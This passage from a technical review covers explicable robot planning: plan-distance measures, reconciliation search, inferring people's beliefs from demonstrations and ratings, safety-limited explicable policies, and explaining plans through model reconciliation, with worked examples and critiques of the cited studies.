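Action distance takes all the different actions in the robot's plan and the expected plan, and calculates the share that only one of the two plans contains:

$$\delta_A=\frac{\text{number of actions found in only one plan}}{\text{number of actions found in at least one plan}}.$$

It is 0 if the plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common.

Causal-link distance, $\delta_C$, uses the same formula with causal links in place of actions. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and another action that needs this fact. For example, driving to the window puts the robot at the window, where it must be to lower the blinds. Kulkarni and colleagues count only links between consecutive actions.

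State-sequence distance compares the states that the two plans pass through, step by step:

$$\delta_S=\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_m+(n-m)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the longer plan and $m$ is the length of the shorter one. The difference $d_k$ between the two states at step $k$ uses the same formula as action distance, but compares facts instead of actions. Each extra step in the longer plan counts as a complete difference.

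In the earlier example, the car signals after changing lanes instead of before. Both plans contain the same four actions, three sideways moves and one signal, so the action distance is 0. For the state-sequence distance, each state consists of the car's position, from 0 in the old lane to 3 in the new one, and whether its signal is on.

| Step | Expected plan (signal first) | Robot's plan (signal last) | Difference |
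|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 0, signal on | position 1 | 1 |
| 2 | position 1, signal on | position 2 | 1 |
| 3 | position 2, signal on | position 3 | 1 |
| 4 | position 3, signal on | position 3, signal on | 0 |

The first three pairs of states have no facts in common, so the distance is 3/4, or 0.75.

This distance depends on what else the model includes. Adding a fact that stays true throughout, such as the car being within the speed limit, lowers it to 0.56. Adding ten such facts lowers it to 0.17, although the car does the same thing and would look just as odd.

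State-sequence distance is also sensitive to timing. Suppose the car waits for one step and then follows the expected plan exactly. Each state is now compared with the wrong one, and the distance is 0.70, almost as large as when the car signals too late. Action distance is only 0.20, because waiting is the only action the plans don't share. This difference is a good reason to use more than one measure.

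Causal links show the late signal only if the model used to find them requires the car to signal before its first sideways move, as the drivers wanted. The expected plan then has three links and the robot's plan has two of them, so the distance is 1/3. If the model lets the car change lanes without signalling, the signal isn't part of any link and the distance is 0.

### When the nearest plan is the strangest

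All three distances can rank plans in the wrong order. The first observer in the bright room expected the robot to lower the blinds, thought using the light switch was almost as good, and didn't know that the robot could block the sun. The table compares the other two plans with the expected one, using facts about the robot's position, the blinds, the lights and whether the room is dim.

| Robot's plan | Action distance | Causal-link distance | State-sequence distance | Extra cost in the mental model |
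|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Block the sun | 0.67 | 1 | 0.20 | not a valid plan |

Blocking the sun looks closer to the expected plan because it also begins with a drive to the window. Learning how much weight to give each distance wouldn't help, because this plan is at least as close by every measure. Any rule that lowers the score as the distances grow would give the highest score to the plan that puzzles this observer most.

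The last column ranks the plans correctly. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) uses cost in this way, treating a plan as close to what the person expects if it costs about as much in the mental model as that model's best plan. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this assumes the robot knows the observer's costs exactly and the observer cares only about cost.

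Researchers looking for diverse plans have found similar faults in measures that compare actions, states or links. Bryce, in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, notes that plans can look different but mean the same thing. He instead compares which landmarks the plans achieve, concentrating on those that a plan can satisfy in more than one way. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* reports that two existing diversity measures failed to tell similar plans apart or to identify plans with unnecessary actions, and such actions are among the things an observer is most likely to notice. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) objects that the usual measures consider only a plan's structure and can miss why two plans differ.

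Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, argue that the earlier distances have no theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results for the same plans. They propose measuring how surprising one plan is to someone who already has the other. They estimate this with a compression program, treating two plans as closer the more one helps the program shorten the other. The program uses only patterns in the plans' descriptions, so its estimate of an observer's surprise doesn't take into account which actions people consider reckless.

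### Learning how distances relate to ratings

Kulkarni and colleagues let the data decide how to combine their three distances. They ask people to mark each action in a plan 1 if it is explicable and 0 if it isn't. The plan's score is the share of actions marked 1, and a regression fits a function $f$ that predicts this score from the distances:

$$\text{score}(\pi^R)\approx f\big(\delta_A,\delta_C,\delta_S\big).$$

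The observer's model may have several optimal plans, and the robot can't determine which one a person had in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues use the one closest to the robot's plan as a stand-in. They find it by weighting the three distances equally, before the regression estimates how much each one matters.

The training data for the car were 40 plans for 16 problems, some sensible and some odd. Nineteen of the 20 drivers rated eight plans each and one rated seven, which gave 159 ratings, or about four per plan. For the delivery robot, two people rated each plan, giving 40 ratings. That total implies 20 plans altogether, which conflicts with the 20 plans for each of 13 problems described in the text.

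Kulkarni and colleagues tried several kinds of regression and compared their $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that each fitted function accounts for.

| Regression method | $R^2$, car | $R^2$, delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Ridge regression gives each distance a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree sorts plans with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action distance is above 0.4, and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. The forest's predictions for the car were off by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for ridge regression. At least in these data, then, the ratings were far from a simple weighted sum of the distances.

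The forest may not predict ratings of new plans this well. Kulkarni and colleagues report the 0.90 after training and don't mention setting any ratings aside for a test. A flexible method can fit 159 ratings closely and still predict new ones poorly. But a decision tree with no limit on its size would fit its training data at least as well as a forest. The tree's lower figures suggest that the researchers either restricted it or did set some ratings aside.

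A fair test would hold back whole plans, and preferably whole problems, rather than ratings chosen at random. With a random choice, some ratings of a plan would probably have ended up in the training data and others in the test. Because all the ratings of a plan share the same three distances, the forest could then have done well by storing each plan's average rating. With only 40 plans for the car and 20 for the delivery robot, the results might also have varied a good deal with the choice of plans.

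### Searching with a score that rises and falls

Most planners rely on the fact that a plan's cost can only grow as the plan gets longer. Once they have found a complete plan, they can discard any unfinished plan that already costs more. Explicability doesn't work this way, because the next action may make the plan more or less explicable.

In Kulkarni and colleagues' lane-change example, observers accept the three sideways moves, so the score after three actions is 3/3. The car then turns on its signal in the new lane, for no reason observers can see, and the score drops to 3/4. A plan's score can also rise after a bad start. If only one of the first two actions makes sense but all of the next six do, the score goes from 1/2 to 7/8.

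Suppose a planner always extends the unfinished plan with the highest score. It would work on the lane change with the late signal first, because that plan has a perfect score until its final action. If the planner stopped at the first complete plan, it would return one with a score of 0.75 and never reach the one with 0.88.

Reconciliation search, the method that Kulkarni and colleagues propose, therefore continues after its first solution. It works as follows:

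1. The designer sets a maximum cost, and the search begins at the initial state.
2. At each step, the planner takes the most promising state it has found so far. If the goal holds there, it saves the plan that led to it.
3. The planner then considers every state that it can reach with one more action, and drops those that would exceed the maximum cost.
4. For each remaining state, it compares the robot's way of getting there with a way of getting there in the observer's model, and the regression turns the distances into a predicted score.
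5. When there is nothing left to explore within the cost limit, the planner returns the saved plan with the highest score.

Kulkarni and colleagues built the search into Fast Downward, a widely used planner. They say it generates every valid, loop-free plan within the limit. In Sreedharan and colleagues' pseudocode, however, the planner reopens an already explored state only if the latest action raised the predicted score. It could therefore miss a route that looks worse at that point but turns out better.

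A less obvious weakness of the fourth step is that the planner compares two ways of reaching the same state without considering whether the observer expects the robot to reach that state at all. A robot on its way to break the light bulbs could score well until it arrived, as long as it took the usual route. If a state is impossible in the observer's model, the planner has no expected way of reaching it to compare with the robot's.

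An exhaustive search can also take a very long time. The car could choose from ten actions, so there are ten billion possible sequences of ten actions, although preconditions rule out most of them. A lower cost limit makes the search faster but may exclude the most explicable plan. Kulkarni and colleagues set a high limit for the car to avoid excluding good plans.

### Did people prefer the plans?

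Kulkarni and colleagues tested the complete method by having new people rate plans for new problems. This is better evidence than the regression's fit because it shows whether the predictions were good enough to choose sensible behaviour.

Ten people rated the car's plans for 13 problems. In all 13, they gave higher scores to the plans from reconciliation search than to the lowest-cost plans from the ordinary planner. In six problems, the explicable plan had the same cost as the ordinary planner's. Several plans tied for the lowest cost in those problems, and the ordinary planner chose among them without regard to which made sense to people. In the other seven, the explicable plan had a higher cost.

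The delivery robot, a Fetch, carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray from one part of an office to another. Nine people rated plans for eight problems from pictures of each stage. The explicable plans again scored higher, but all of them were less efficient because the robot made separate trips with the drinks. Plans in which it stacked cups on top of devices got the lowest scores.

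These results show that people preferred the chosen plans to plans made without any regard for observers, but not how much the learned distance contributed. The observer's model of the delivery task already gave risky actions a heavy penalty, so a robot that simply chose a plan that scored well in that model might also have made separate trips. Measuring the distance's contribution would have required comparing reconciliation search with a simpler way of using the same model. The researchers didn't make that comparison, nor did they compare reconciliation search with the labelling method.

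### Why the robot still needs its own model

The robot can't plan with the observer's model alone, because the expected plan may be impossible for it or have a very high cost. The first version of Kulkarni and colleagues' paper, *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), describes a robot crossing a grid in which some cells have a glass floor. The observer expects the robot to take the shortest route, which has four moves. But the robot needs special sensors on the reflective glass, which raises the cost of those cells, so its own best route has six moves. The two routes contain seven different moves and share three of them, so the action distance is 4/7. The robot needs its own model to calculate the cost of reducing this distance to 0.

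Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to drive between two tables. The robot doesn't fit through the gap and has to go around, so no search will find the expected plan. They suggest changing the restaurant instead, by placing two barriers so that customers would expect the robot to go around.

This kind of redesign has to balance how inexplicable the robot's best remaining behaviour is, how much the changes cost, and how much they add to the cost of the robot's plans. If the last were ignored, a designer could lock the robot in a cage, where its behaviour would be perfectly explicable but it would never serve anyone. Barriers are a one-time expense, whereas conforming to expectations adds to the robot's plan cost on every trip, so barriers make most sense where the robot repeats the same jobs.

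### Other planning settings

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) keeps the explicit model but lets the person's expectations change as they watch. It also assumes the person sees the robot as noisily rational, so they expect it to favor the best plan in their model but sometimes choose a slightly worse one. In the bright room, a person who expected the robot to use the blinds would also consider the light switch, which a method limited to optimal plans would leave out. But the 2021 method requires the robot's model and the person's model to come from the same space of possible models.

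To compute plan distances for the car, Kulkarni and colleagues had to match some actions by hand because the actions had different names in the two models. They expect the distances themselves to need rethinking when an expert and a layperson describe a task at different levels of detail.

Most of the other recent work uses the observer's model at least partly to explain the robot's plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) translates the problem into one that a classical planner can solve, so that a single plan can combine conforming to the observer's expectations with explaining. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) uses the difference between the robot's model and the user's expectations to choose which actions the robot should mention, and in what order. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) keeps separate models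 for the person and the machine, and uses the differences between them to explain why a problem has no solution. It deals with tasks that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as controlling a water level.

Researchers are still studying plan distances too. ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), a workshop on human-aware and explainable planning, included a new plan distance for revising multi-agent missions, and a task planner that takes agents' expectations into account.

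## Can expectations be inferred from how people act or which behaviour they choose?

Writing a second planning model takes an expert or a survey, and someone has to revise the model when the task changes. A robot could instead try to infer a person's expectations from how they carry out the task, how they steer the robot, or which of two robot behaviours they choose.

People may not expect a robot to do a task the way they do it themselves. If they steer the robot by remote control, though, their commands depend partly on how they think it will respond. A person's choice between two robot behaviours can depend on what they want, what they believe, or both.

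### Why a demonstration has more than one explanation

Inverse reinforcement learning is a common way to infer aims from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that rates each step, and a program learns to maximise the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it, much as inverse optimal control infers the cost function behind a movement.

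Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, build on a version that treats the person as noisily rational. The person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

$R$ is the reward, $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts that value because it lies in the future. $T$, called the dynamics, gives the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The person's behaviour depends only on $Q$, which combines the reward with the dynamics the person believes in. If those beliefs are false and the program uses the true dynamics, it will attribute the effect of the false beliefs to the reward.

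Suppose someone steers a delivery robot across a yard. The direct route takes 2 units of time but crosses a patch of ice, and the way round takes 6. Here are two people with different reasons to avoid the ice, with invented numbers:

| | Wants to keep the ice smooth for skating | Thinks the robot has a 50% chance of getting stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the direct route | 2 | 2 |
| Extra cost of the ice | 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
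| Total for the direct route | 7 | 7 |
| Total for the way round | 6 | 6 |

If both people are noisily rational, each goes around the ice with a probability of 0.73, so watching them make this choice a thousand times wouldn't show who had which reason. But if the robot has studded tyres and never gets stuck, it should take the direct route for the second person and stay off the ice for the first.

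Both people would probably expect the robot to go round, so the robot doesn't need to know their reasons if it only has to avoid surprising them. Those reasons matter once the robot tells them about its tyres, because only the second person would then change their mind.

False beliefs matter less if they hardly change what a person does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The error in the inferred reward correlated strongly with how much the false belief changed their behaviour. In one environment, the change in behaviour predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did.

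### Learning what someone believes about the controls

Reddy and colleagues make the problem easier by first having people do tasks with a known reward. The program can then attribute whatever looks odd to their beliefs. It searches for the dynamics $T_\phi$ that make the observed actions most probable:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $D_i$ contains the person's actions in task $i$. The program calculates $\pi_i$ from the known reward for that task and from the same $T_\phi$ for all tasks. In the yard, the experimenter could tell people that only speed matters and that getting stuck costs 10 units. Anyone who still avoided the ice would reveal how likely they thought the robot was to get stuck.

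A single task isn't enough to infer what a person expects each action to do, even when the reward is known. A belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain any action. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They also try assuming that the person expects each action to lead to a state that some action can really reach, as when someone mixes up "left" and "down".

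They tested both remedies on simulated users of a 7 × 7 grid who were confused about the controls. More tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate. The restriction helped when the user mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere, but less consistently when the confusion varied from place to place. Once the program had learned these beliefs, it could also infer an accurate reward from the user's misguided behaviour, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not do. A method that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

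Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The game had nine landing sites, and each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The program tested 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To assist them, it calculated where a player's command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then issued the command that came closest to that result in the real game.

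With assistance, people had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The inferred physics was therefore useful, but it may not be what people believed. A player who understood the game perfectly but couldn't react in time would also play as if it were slower. Assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much calculation.

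This matters if the robot uses the result to predict what an observer expects. Someone who is only watching doesn't have to react in time, so their expectations may be more accurate than their steering would suggest. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed and that the program knows the real dynamics. In the continuous tasks, it described a person's beliefs with at most seven numbers. A household robot's task model could easily have more preconditions than that.

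### Feedback has the same problem

A person who rates the robot's behaviour doesn't need to know how to operate it, but their ratings can also reflect false beliefs. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood, so it cleans every room except the living room. A user unaware of the problem gives it a low rating. A program that assumed the user understood the robot might conclude they didn't want the other rooms cleaned.

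Gong and Zhang's method infers both the reward and the believed dynamics from ratings. It assumes that a person works out how the robot should behave and gives higher ratings to behaviour that matches:

$$\text{rating}=\gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Here $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each of the $n$ actions under the person's reward and beliefs. If the robot takes two actions whose probabilities under $\pi$ are 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 6 out of 10. Gong and Zhang tested the method on simulated users who thought, for example, that "up" and "down" were reversed, and on people who saw coffee-serving robots with a misleading appearance. They report that it recovered people's preferences, while methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct could infer the exact opposite. Their method needs a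 list of features that the reward may depend on.

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that people's beliefs about the dynamics affect their feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this with a randomised trial of 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a game character who had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some read that the ground was stable, others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They then chose between two routes, dragged a route into a different shape, and placed obstacles to make Elfie replan. They never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't learn from the outcomes.

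Everyone had the same goal, but the instructions changed how dangerous people thought the edges were, and this affected their feedback. The effect appeared with all three kinds of feedback, on maps that showed ice and on maps that showed grass. A robot learning from the routes alone could have mistaken fear of slipping for a preference for long routes. The researchers could randomly assign only the instructions, not people's beliefs, so some people may have followed what they took to be a hint. To reduce this risk, the instructions described the ground without recommending a route.

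Carefully chosen comparisons can help separate goals from beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of people who want a robot to reach a treasure quickly but hold different beliefs about the grid it moves on. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and another shows it taking two steps that seem to bring it closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer the first clip, while someone who thinks there is a dead end on the left will prefer the second.

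Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its rewards plus the value the person sees in the state where it ends:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

If two clips end in the same state, $V(s_T)$ cancels out, and the choice depends only on the rewards. Comparisons between clips with different endings then show what the person believes about the future. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward and a value function that fit all of a person's choices recover the person's goals, even if the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that some reward can express what the person wants, and that the person prefers the clip with the future they imagine to be better.

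In the yard, the robot could show both people a clip in which it crosses the ice and arrives safely, and another in which it goes round to the same door. The person who feared it would get stuck should now prefer the direct route, while the skater should still object. But this works only if people judge what happened in the clip. Someone who thought the crossing reckless might object even though it ended well.

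### Learning what looks expected

A robot may not need to separate goals from beliefs if it only wants to match expectations. *Explicable Policy Search*, also by Gong and Zhang, uses a single stand-in reward $u$ for both. People watch two short clips of the robot and say which one is more expected, not which one they prefer. The method assumes that they choose clip $\sigma_1$ over $\sigma_2$ with probability

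$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma_1}u(s,a)}{\exp\sum_{\sigma_1}u(s,a)+\exp\sum_{\sigma_2}u(s,a)},$$

and adjusts $u$ to fit their answers. An unexpected action lowers $u$, and so does an outcome that the person thinks unlikely. The paper writes $u$ as a function of the state and action alone, so it can't fully represent surprise at an outcome when the same action can have several.

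The robot then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{robot}}\,\|\,p_{\text{person}}\big).$$

The first term is the robot's own expected reward, or return. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for differing from what the person expects. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the probabilities of the robot's behaviours differ from the probabilities the person would assign to them. Suppose the person expects the robot to go left 70% of the time and right 30%. A robot that always goes left gets a penalty of 0.36 before multiplying by $\lambda$, while one that goes left 70% of the time gets none. Under the nearest-plan measure used for task plans, both robots would be perfectly explicable if the person's expected plans included both routes.

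As a side effect, the penalty gives the robot a reason to prefer places where the outcomes of its actions are more random. Its choices matter less there, so its behaviour is more likely to match by chance what the person expected. On an icy road, this could draw the robot towards danger.

In two of the simulated tests, the observer thought the robot would slip on ice but could easily handle sand. The robot actually handled ice well, but sand could trap it in one test and only carried a higher penalty in the other. The table shows the average return, where reaching the goal was worth 100.

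| What the robot learned from | Sand can trap it | Sand only costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward and expectations, with a stand-in reward | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Own reward only | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| Expectations only | −50.8 | 26.5 |
| Own reward and expectations, by multiplying two policies | −178.8 | 90.1 |

The robot with the stand-in reward drove over the ice when sand could trap it. When sand only lowered its reward, it drove over the sand, as the observer expected. Gong and Zhang set $\lambda$ by hand, between 2.0 and 2.8. The returns show that the method kept the robot safe, but the explicability scores are harder to interpret. By definition they can't be above zero, yet many are above 90, and the scores are close to the returns.

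A driving study tested the method with people. In the study, the car in front of an automated car braked suddenly on a sleety road, where braking doesn't work well. Twelve of the 14 people who provided valid training data still expected the automated car to slow down effectively. A car that learned only from people's expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. A car that used only its own reward changed lanes at once. The car trained with the stand-in reward braked first and then changed lanes.

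Eleven other people rated the three cars from 1 to 10. The car with the stand-in reward averaged 7.6, the one that followed expectations 5.9, and the one that changed lanes immediately 5.0. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.037), but the test treated the 33 ratings as coming from 33 different people. The paper doesn't report whether the first car was rated significantly higher than the second.

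Unlike *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, the method also assumes that people don't correct their beliefs while they watch.

### Limiting how far the robot follows expectations

Braking before changing lanes was a good compromise, but nothing in the objective guarantees one. With a large enough $\lambda$, the robot could accept any loss to match an expectation. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, replace the weighted sum with a limit. The robot chooses the policy with the highest return in the person's model, but only from those that meet the condition

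$$V^{\pi}_{R}(s)\ \ge\ \delta\,V^{*}_{R}(s)\quad\text{in every state } s.$$

$V^{\pi}_{R}$ is the policy's return in the robot's own model, $V^{*}_{R}$ is the best possible return there, and $\delta$ is a number up to 1 that the designer chooses.

In their example, a robot arm hands a person a box. It can put the box at A, which is closer to the person but next to a cup, or at B. The person expects A and can't see whether the cup contains water, which could cause an electric shock if it spilled. Suppose A is worth 10 to the robot if nothing spills and B is worth 9. A full cup has a 5% chance of spilling, and a spill lowers the value by 100. In the person's model, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8.

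| | Cup full | Cup empty |
|---|---|---|
| A in the robot's model | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| B in the robot's model | 9 | 9 |
| Minimum return if $\delta=0.9$ | 8.1 | 9 |
| Robot's choice | B | A |

A robot that added the two models' values would put the box beside the full cup if it gave the person's model more than twice the weight of its own. With the limit, the robot never makes that choice, whatever the weights. It still does what the person expects when the cup is empty, because A is then good enough in its own model.

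The designer has to choose $\delta$ carefully, because at 0.5 the minimum return for the full cup would be 4.5 and the robot could put the box at A again. The condition also works only with positive returns. If the best possible return were −10, a $\delta$ of 0.9 would require a return of at least −9, which no policy could achieve.

Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour has a low return in the robot's model. The limit therefore protects people from their own mistaken expectations but not from the designer's mistakes. With no penalty for damage in its model, the robot in the bright room could still break the bulbs, and the limit might even rule out using the light switch, which had a lower return.

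The condition must hold in every state, so there can be several best policies when one matches expectations better in some states and another does better elsewhere. One of the paper's search methods finds all of these policies, and a faster method finds only one. Both methods must be given the robot's model and the person's model in advance.

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, apply such limits to a robot that is still learning how to act. The robot tries to behave as people expect while keeping its task reward above one limit and a separate safety cost below another. Because the safety cost is separate, the designer doesn't have to assume that everything dangerous also lowers the task reward. They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, and on a real robot arm that set a table. They assume that the stand-in reward is already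 available, so someone still has to collect the comparisons. The safety limit applies only to the average, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally do something dangerous.

### Working backwards from a stated reward

People sometimes tell a robot directly what reward to maximise. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that this reward is also evidence of what the person expects the robot to do, because they chose it believing that a robot maximising it would behave as they wanted. If they are wrong about what the robot can do, it may maximise the reward and still do something they never intended.

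In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up which is which. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor will make the robot press the wrong switch. They use this example to prove that there may be no "true" reward that produces the desired behaviour in both the supervisor's model and the robot's. The example works because the robot can't act in the end states, so the supervisor has to reward pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the robot would find the right switch.

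The robot therefore shouldn't simply maximise the stated reward. In the version that Mechergui and Sreedharan tested, the person expects the robot to visit some states and avoid others, and the robot works out which ones these might be:

1. It finds all the best plans for the stated reward in the person's model.
2. It treats every state that none of these plans visits as possibly forbidden, and every state that all of them visit as possibly required.
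3. It looks for a plan in its own model that avoids the first group and visits the second.
4. If there is no such plan, it asks about the states that are in the way, removes those that don't matter, and tries again.

Suppose a person rewards a robot for reaching the door quickly and doesn't know that it can climb over the table. Every plan the person has in mind goes around the table, so they might want the robot to stay off it without having said so. If the robot considered only the reward, it would climb over. Instead, it goes around if it can, and if a chair blocks the way, it asks whether it has to avoid the table.

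Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their method with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the person's true reward. They used five kinds of grid problem in four sizes, with five random versions of each. The table shows the averages for the largest grids.

| Problem | Questions asked by their method | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
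|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddles, 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method took less than four minutes on average, even on the slowest of these grids. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan state that their method never produces a plan that violates an expectation, although it may fail to find a plan. The printed formulas don't quite ensure this, because they require the robot to visit each required state with a frequency of "at least zero", which is true of any plan. They should require a frequency above zero.

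Inverse reward design didn't include questions to the user, so part of the difference comes from the extra information in the answers. Those answers came from a program that always identified correctly which states mattered, whereas a person might find 14 questions about individual squares tiresome or answer some wrongly. The method also needs the person's model to interpret the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning that model first, with methods like those of Reddy and colleagues or Gong and Zhang.

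## How can a robot explain its plan when it is unsure what the person believes?

Model reconciliation lets a robot keep its best plan and correct the person's beliefs that make the plan look odd. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a search problem. Earlier planners had mostly justified a plan in terms of their own model, which may help an expert debug the planner but does not help someone with a different model in mind.

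In Chakraborti and colleagues' method, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's mental model that makes its plan optimal in that model. They at first assumed that the robot knew the mental model exactly. Later methods let the robot be unsure about parts of it, ask questions, or learn from a conversation.

### The fewest corrections that will do

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of corrections and $M^R_h+\mathcal{E}$ the mental model after the person has accepted them. The corrections explain the robot's optimal plan $\pi$ if

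$$C(\pi,\,M^R_h+\mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M^R_h+\mathcal{E}}.$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Each correction either adds something found only in the robot's model or removes something found only in the mental model, so the robot can't make its plan look good by inventing a fact.

To move a block, the Fetch robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. In the robot's model, driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person knows none of these three things, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. The robot could mention all three, but it only needs to say that driving requires a tucked arm. Once the person knows that, they can't think of a shorter plan.

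This shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. If they find out that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect the robot to tuck its arm and then crouch, because they don't know that tucking does both. Explaining instead that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it would have prevented this. With these two corrections, the plan stays optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. This longer explanation doesn't contain the shorter one.

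The definition also accepts ties. In the bright room, the robot's best plan was to stand in the sun, at a cost of 3. The first observer didn't know about this option and thought lowering the blinds would also cost 3. If the robot describes the option, and the whole action counts as one correction, its plan ties with the blinds and the explanation is complete. The observer might still ask why the robot didn't lower the blinds. The answer is that the robot's arm makes lowering them cost 7, but the method leaves this out because the robot's plan is already optimal.

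### Searching through models

To find the smallest set of corrections, the robot searches through possible models of itself instead of possible plans. It starts with the mental model and tries each correction alone, then pairs, and so on. After each change, it works out the best plan in the new model and checks whether its own plan is equally good. With $n$ differences there are up to $2^n$ sets to try, and each requires solving a planning problem. The robot can save time by first trying corrections that involve actions in its own plan or in the plan the person currently expects.

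In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a search-and-rescue robot that has to take a picture inside a damaged building. Its commander is outside with an old map and expects it to go from P1 to P8, but rubble now blocks that way. The collapse has also opened a way from P6 through P7 to P5, which the robot's best route uses. The table shows why the robot has to make three corrections to justify that route.

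| What the robot tells the commander | What the commander then expects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The usual route, from P1 to P8 |
| P6–P7 and P7–P5 are open | Still the usual route |
| P1–P8 is blocked | Clearing the rubble between P2 and P3 and going that way |
| All three | The robot's best route |

### Explaining or conforming

The third row suggests a compromise. If the robot clears the rubble between P2 and P3, it has more work to do but needs only one correction. Chakraborti and colleagues' planner, called MEGA, considers such compromises while it is choosing the plan. It looks for the plan and explanation that minimise

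$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi,M^R)-C^*_{M^R}\big),$$

provided that the plan is optimal in the corrected mental model. $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is how much more the plan costs the robot than its best one. The designer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how many corrections a unit of extra cost is worth.

Suppose clearing the rubble takes the robot 4 extra units. The compromise then scores $1+4\alpha$ and the best route scores 3, so the robot takes the best route if $\alpha$ is greater than 0.5. With $\alpha=0$, it chooses whichever plan needs the least explaining. Even that plan may need some explanation, as it does here, because the route the commander expected no longer exists. Planners that only try to match what the person expects cannot handle this case.

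Explaining a plan can also take longer than acting as the person expects. In another of the paper's examples, a Mars rover has been updated to carry rock and soil samples together. A Martian who spied on the old version thinks the rover must collect and report samples before it takes a picture. The rover can explain six differences between its model and the Martian's, or it can perform several unnecessary actions to avoid alarming the Martian.

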